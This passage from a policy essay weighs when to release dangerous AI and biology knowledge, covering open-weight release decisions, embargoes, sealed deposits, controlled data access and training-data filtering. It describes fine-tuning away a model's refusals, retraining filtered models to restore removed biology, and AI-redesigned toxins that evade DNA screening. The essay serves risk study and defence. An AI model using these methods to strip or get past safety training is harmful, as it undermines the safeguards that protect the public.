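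Kapoor and colleagues also note that their method doesn't weigh the harm of a release against its benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

Tse and colleagues suggest a stricter standard. They would judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-funded group could make from it, and would accept less capability in an open model than in a closed one. They would also consider how much harm society could absorb at the time. That last test is hard to apply, because an open model is available at once to countries with excellent defences and countries with none.

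### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. In August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, described how they had trained the larger version to stop refusing dangerous requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They were imitating a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with other companies' open models:

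| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests used by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Level or slightly better on three, clearly better on one |
| Outside biology tests | About the same on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Hacking tests | Never better | Not compared |

OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level of risk, a level that a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

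This study was much more demanding than a check on whether the released model refuses bad requests, because it tested what an attacker could make the model do with extra training. The other open models did not get that training, so the comparison probably exaggerates the danger gpt-oss added. But the training data were fairly small and the tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also assessing a product that it wanted to release.

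Wallace and colleagues also looked at a possible remedy, which is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that there is less for anyone to bring back later. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model that had seen all of it. Removing the material thoroughly seems to work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that this can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Tse and colleagues add that such a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

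The reassuring result applies to one model at one time. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through a 32-step attack in AISI's tests before stalling. The tests were different, but open models had clearly improved a lot. Wallace and colleagues expected this and advised developers to consider total as well as marginal risk. They warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the "High" level.

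### How soon others would release the same thing

A release changes less if somebody else would soon have published something similar. One way to estimate how soon is to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI combined scores from many tests and found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind. The average rises to six months if an open model must score higher than a closed one to count as having caught up. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't practise for, and some companies keep their best closed models to themselves.

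In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good on short tasks as closed models from February, but on long simulated attacks it only matched a model from the previous November. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on its own measure of hacking ability. Epoch's figure gives little support to the idea that the lag is about to vanish, though it doesn't show that the lag has grown, because the two organisations use different tests.

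A lag of a few months can still be a large difference in ability. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The gap is large despite the short lag because closed models improved sharply in April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in its records. AISI doesn't claim to know whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

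If a leading company had released the weights of its best model in early 2026, the public would have had that level of ability perhaps four to seven months sooner. A company that releases a model only as good as existing open ones hardly changes when the public gets that ability.

This reasoning has a weakness when many developers use it. Suppose five laboratories discover the same dangerous technique in the same month. Each can truthfully say that its own decision hardly matters, because the other four will publish anyway. If all five publish for that reason, later people lose a choice they would have kept if all five had refused. Earlier releases also shorten the lag, because developers who are behind catch up faster when the leaders publish their techniques.

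### When a few months matter

Releasing a model normally does little good or harm if others would soon release an equally good one. Suppose an open model gives its users 10 units of benefit a month and causes 4 units of harm a month through misuse. If others would release an equally good model in 24 months, publishing now has a net benefit of $24 \times (10 - 4) = 144$. If they would do so in four months, the net benefit is only 24. Someone born in 2060 would hardly care about either figure, since a small lead in knowledge matters less and less to later generations.

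The calculation changes if people can use the interval to protect themselves. Suppose that 100 hospitals also have a weakness in their computers, and repair it at a rate of 20 hospitals a month. As soon as an open model can exploit the weakness, criminals attack every hospital that has not yet made the repair, at a cost of 1 each. If the model comes out now, they attack all 100. If nobody releases one for four months, they attack only 20, so publishing now causes 80 extra attacks:

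| How soon others would match the release | Benefit | Ordinary misuse | Extra hospital attacks | Net value of publishing now | Net value if no hospital makes repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40 | 16 | 80 | −56 | 24 |
| 12 months | 120 | 48 | 100 | −28 | 72 |
| 24 months | 240 | 96 | 100 | 44 | 144 |

With a four-month lead, publishing now does more harm than good, even though the benefits are two and a half times as large as the ordinary misuse. Publishing would be worthwhile if the hospitals were going to do nothing with those months. So the argument that others will soon catch up is weakest when defenders are already at work. Whether the last 20 hospitals were ready would depend on whether the lead was four months or seven, both within the range that AISI measured.

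The timing of rules can matter too. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. If a government makes screening compulsory before an open model can help people design such sequences, later generations inherit a protection that still works once everyone has the model. If the law comes too late, someone may already have ordered a dangerous sequence.

In the hospital example, waiting is useful because it gives people time to make repairs. This differs from quasi-option value, which comes from learning more before making a choice. Neither benefit requires waiting until others catch up. A developer with a 24-month lead could publish after five months, when every hospital was ready, which would give up 30 in net benefits and prevent 100 attacks.

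## Delayed, conditional and sealed ways to pass knowledge on

An embargo delays release until a set date or event, as when a developer holds back a model for five months while hospitals repair their computers. To leave knowledge to successors without giving it to everyone now, the developer can also deposit a sealed copy with a custodian, let a custodian share it with approved users, publish results without the method, or release the work without its hazardous content.

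| Arrangement | Who holds the knowledge | What triggers release | If the holder fails | What people lose meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Its creator | A date or an event | It may vanish, unless someone else has a copy | All outside use and checking |
| Sealed deposit | An archive | A date, or the depositor's request | Another archive can take over, if someone has arranged this | All outside use and checking |
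| Controlled access | A custodian and the users it approves | Approval of each user | Approved users still know it, but their agreements may stop them from sharing it | Use by everyone else |
| Results without methods | The creator keeps the method | Nothing, unless the creator decides to publish | People keep the results but must rediscover the method | New results of the same kind |
| Hazardous content left out | Everyone has the rest | Nothing, for the missing part | People keep what they downloaded | Legitimate work that needs the missing part |

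### Sealed envelopes in Paris

Since 1735 the French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes from people who want to prove when they made a discovery without publishing it. Under its *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the depositor can ask the Academy to open the envelope or return it. After at least 100 years the Academy opens the envelopes it still has, and it may destroy anything it sees fit to.

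People deposited more than 16,000 sealed envelopes with the French Academy of Sciences between 1735 and 1983, according to *Innovations et secrets, les « plis cachetés » de l'Académie des sciences*. Engineers and doctors each outnumbered Academy members among the depositors. The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission* reports that about 50 more envelopes arrive each year, and that one contained the earliest known intelligible recording of singing.

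The envelopes let scientists secure credit for a discovery without sharing it. They also outlast their authors, because the Academy opens them even if everyone else has forgotten them. But after a century without use, most of the techniques inside will probably interest mainly historians.

### Secrets with an expiry date

The American government keeps its secrets for shorter periods. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010), classified records of permanent historical value become public after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies can claim exemptions on nine grounds, including that a record would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. After 50 years, the only standard exemptions are for human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of such weapons. Agencies can ask to keep other information secret "in extraordinary cases", and an interagency panel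 decides.

The order also makes release the default when a record affects several agencies. Each agency has a limited time, usually one to three years, to decide whether to object, and loses its say if it misses the deadline. Delay therefore makes release more likely, unlike in most bureaucracies, where it helps keep records secret.

FAS's *New Exemptions from 50 Year Declassification Approved* (2014) found that most national security agencies had already obtained permission to withhold some information beyond 50 years. James David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (2013) describes how presidents after Bill Clinton postponed the deadlines of his 1995 declassification programme and added exemptions. Members of the public can appeal, but most appeals take many years, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024).

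Even the people who created a record may be unable to get it released. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 wanted the public to see its records, which include interviews with the president and vice president. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) criticizes agencies for still keeping the records classified. The agencies haven't missed the 25-year deadline for automatic declassification, but historians have had to do without the records for two decades, and some of the people who could have explained them have presumably died.

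The order also does little for records that officials consider unimportant. A record with no permanent historical value can stay classified until an agency destroys it. Someone who judged Radon's theorem by its uses in 1940 might well have put it in that category.

### Biological data for approved users

Controlled access lets some people use dangerous knowledge while others wait. In late 2023, scientists at Microsoft and elsewhere began studying whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that companies that make DNA to order would fail to recognise them. They found that it could. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they spent ten months working in secret with these companies and others on better screening software, and published in *Science* in October 2025, after the companies had widely adopted the new software.

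The published paper leaves out the most sensitive data and code. A non-profit called IBBIS holds them in tiers based on how dangerous they are. A researcher who wants them must say who she is, where she works and what she plans to do. If a committee of biosecurity experts approves, she signs an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

This scheme makes more provision for later generations than most. It allows material to be released once the risk has fallen, and a trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work permanently. The scheme is too new for anyone to know whether these arrangements will still work in fifty years.

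In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of restriction for new data about viruses. The lowest level has no restrictions and covers the vast majority of biological data. The highest covers changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. To use the most sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computer and receive only results that had passed a check. Restrictions would end for any virus causing a major outbreak, because fast sharing could then save many lives.

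The proposal covers only new data because high-risk data cannot be recalled once they are on the open web, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would apply similar checks to people who want to use certain biological AI models.

According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), data can be easy to find and reuse even when access is controlled. Later researchers can use a public catalogue to learn what a custodian holds and how to apply for it.

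But officials may restrict access too much. FABBS (2026), a federation of scientific societies, objects that a draft National Institutes of Health policy applies rules designed for national security threats to all controlled data, without distinguishing data that identify people from other data. If researchers must apply to use every harmless dataset, some useful research will never start.

### Anthropic's old models

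In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will also interview each model when retiring it and keep the transcript with a report on how people used the model. One of its reasons is that researchers can still learn a lot by comparing old models with new ones.

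Anthropic has promised to preserve model weights, but the promise doesn't entitle anyone else to use them. Anthropic has set no release date and named no outside custodian or successor, so if the company closed, the promise would end when it was most needed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights if that happens and hold them until they are safe to release.

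Access to retired models so far depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and to others who apply. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic explains that the cost of keeping models available rises with each one, and that it isn't promising the same for every future model. Weights alone don't reveal how a model was trained, so the company could also deposit its code and logs with an outside archive, though that archive would be a very attractive target for thieves.

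### Leaving out dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can release an AI model to everyone and still withhold dangerous knowledge. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on data from which they had removed text about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

The researchers first listed suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a milder version used a second AI model to keep some harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

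They then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the multiple-choice questions, so they removed those whose answers other models could guess without reading the question. They also used a version of the test that didn't show the possible answers side by side, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge, the filtered models did about as well as ordinary models.

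O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. One of those safeguards stopped working when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

But the attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and someone with access to those chips could probably continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since the set they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to develop. Bloomfield and colleagues report a less encouraging result for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Further training on human viruses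 made it better at predicting their sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The two experiments measured different abilities, but together they suggest that filtering works best when the missing data are hard to obtain.

The main remaining weakness is that someone can give the model the missing information later. The filtered models answered well when a question came with the summary of a relevant biology paper. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The models were also small, and making a weapon takes much more than answering exam questions well.

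### One method under five arrangements

Suppose a laboratory invents a training method that makes AI much better at designing proteins. Chemists could use it to make medicines. Someone might also use it to design a poison that DNA companies fail to recognise, but nobody knows how likely that is. The companies need three years to improve their screening. If the laboratory published the method, 1,000 research teams would use it, whereas a custodian who controlled access would approve 200.

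| Arrangement | After 5 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo until the screening is ready | All 1,000 teams have had the method for two years | Successors inherit 47 years of improvements |
| Sealed deposit for 50 years | Only the laboratory can use the method | Successors open instructions that no outsider has tested, with code that may not run |
| Controlled access with no end date | 200 teams use the method, correct it and train students | Approved teams can still use it, if the custodian still has money |
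| Results without the method | Anyone can test the medicines the laboratory designed | The medicines may still work, but successors can't design new ones this way |
| A model trained without data on poisons, and no method | Anyone can run the model and adapt it | Successors can study an old model but can't apply the method to better data |

The last arrangement keeps the method secret because anyone with data on poisons could use the method to train a model without the gap. Filtering is therefore a better safeguard when a model is released than when a technique is. Bloomfield and colleagues make the related argument that controlling the most dangerous data would make it less worrying to release models openly.

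Counting how many years each team can use the method gives a rough comparison. Publishing at once would provide 5,000 team-years in the first five years and 50,000 in fifty. Permanent controlled access would provide 1,000 and 10,000. If the laboratory used controlled access for three years and then published, the totals would be

$$3 \times 200 + 2 \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}600 \quad\text{and}\quad 3 \times 200 + 47 \times 1{,}000 = 47{,}600$$

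Over fifty years, the temporary restriction prevents about 5% of the method's potential use, while a permanent one prevents 80%. The laboratory should probably choose controlled access followed by publication, and leave a copy with a second archive in case it closes during the first three years. These totals don't measure harm. If the screening never worked, publication in year three could be a disaster, so release should depend on a successful test of the screening as well as on the date.

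### Power, mistakes and lost skills

Whoever decides when the test has succeeded gains power over everyone who is waiting. If the laboratory decides, it can keep selling medicines designed with the method while telling competitors that the world isn't ready. A patent would at least have required it to publish a description of the method. An independent committee has less to gain from refusing, but it has a reason to be too cautious, since its members would be blamed for approving a poisoner and would rarely hear about the medicines that rejected applicants might have found.

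American secrecy rules suggest a partial remedy. When an agency wants to keep a record secret beyond the usual deadline, it must name a date or "a specific and independently verifiable event" that will end the secrecy. A custodian of AI techniques could be required to do the same, and the restriction could lapse every few years unless outsiders renewed it. Such rules need enforcement. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) found defects in eight of the nine agency classification guides it examined, including one that did not properly specify when secrecy should end.

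Nobody can correct a mistake in a sealed envelope. Approved users can find mistakes, but their confidentiality agreements may stop them from warning anyone else. A custodian could reduce this problem by publishing corrections that don't reveal the method. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter removed but published the filter's code, so others can examine how it works.

Tacit knowledge is harder to seal because people carry it, and they retire. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* proposes that Anthropic restart its old models from time to time, noting that reinstalling the software they depend on might be difficult. That difficulty is a good reason to restart them. A custodian could go further and ask a new team every five years to use a sealed method from the written instructions alone. Wherever the team got stuck, any surviving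 inventors could add what they had forgotten to write down.

### When someone else finds it first

A restriction achieves little once somebody else has published the same method. If there is a 10% chance of this happening each year, a method has a 73% chance of still being secret after three years, but only about a 0.5% chance after fifty. A fifty-year seal would keep the method secret for less than ten years on average. In AI the time may be much shorter, since the best open models trailed closed ones by only months in 2026.

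Rediscovery is therefore a strong objection to long secrecy but a weak one to short delays. Microsoft and its partners needed only ten months to develop better screening, and they could begin at once because they knew exactly what the danger was.

Rediscovery can also happen in secret. If a criminal group rediscovered the laboratory's method in year two of a sealed deposit, the DNA companies would not know what to look for. Under controlled access, the companies could already have been using the method for two years to test their screening.
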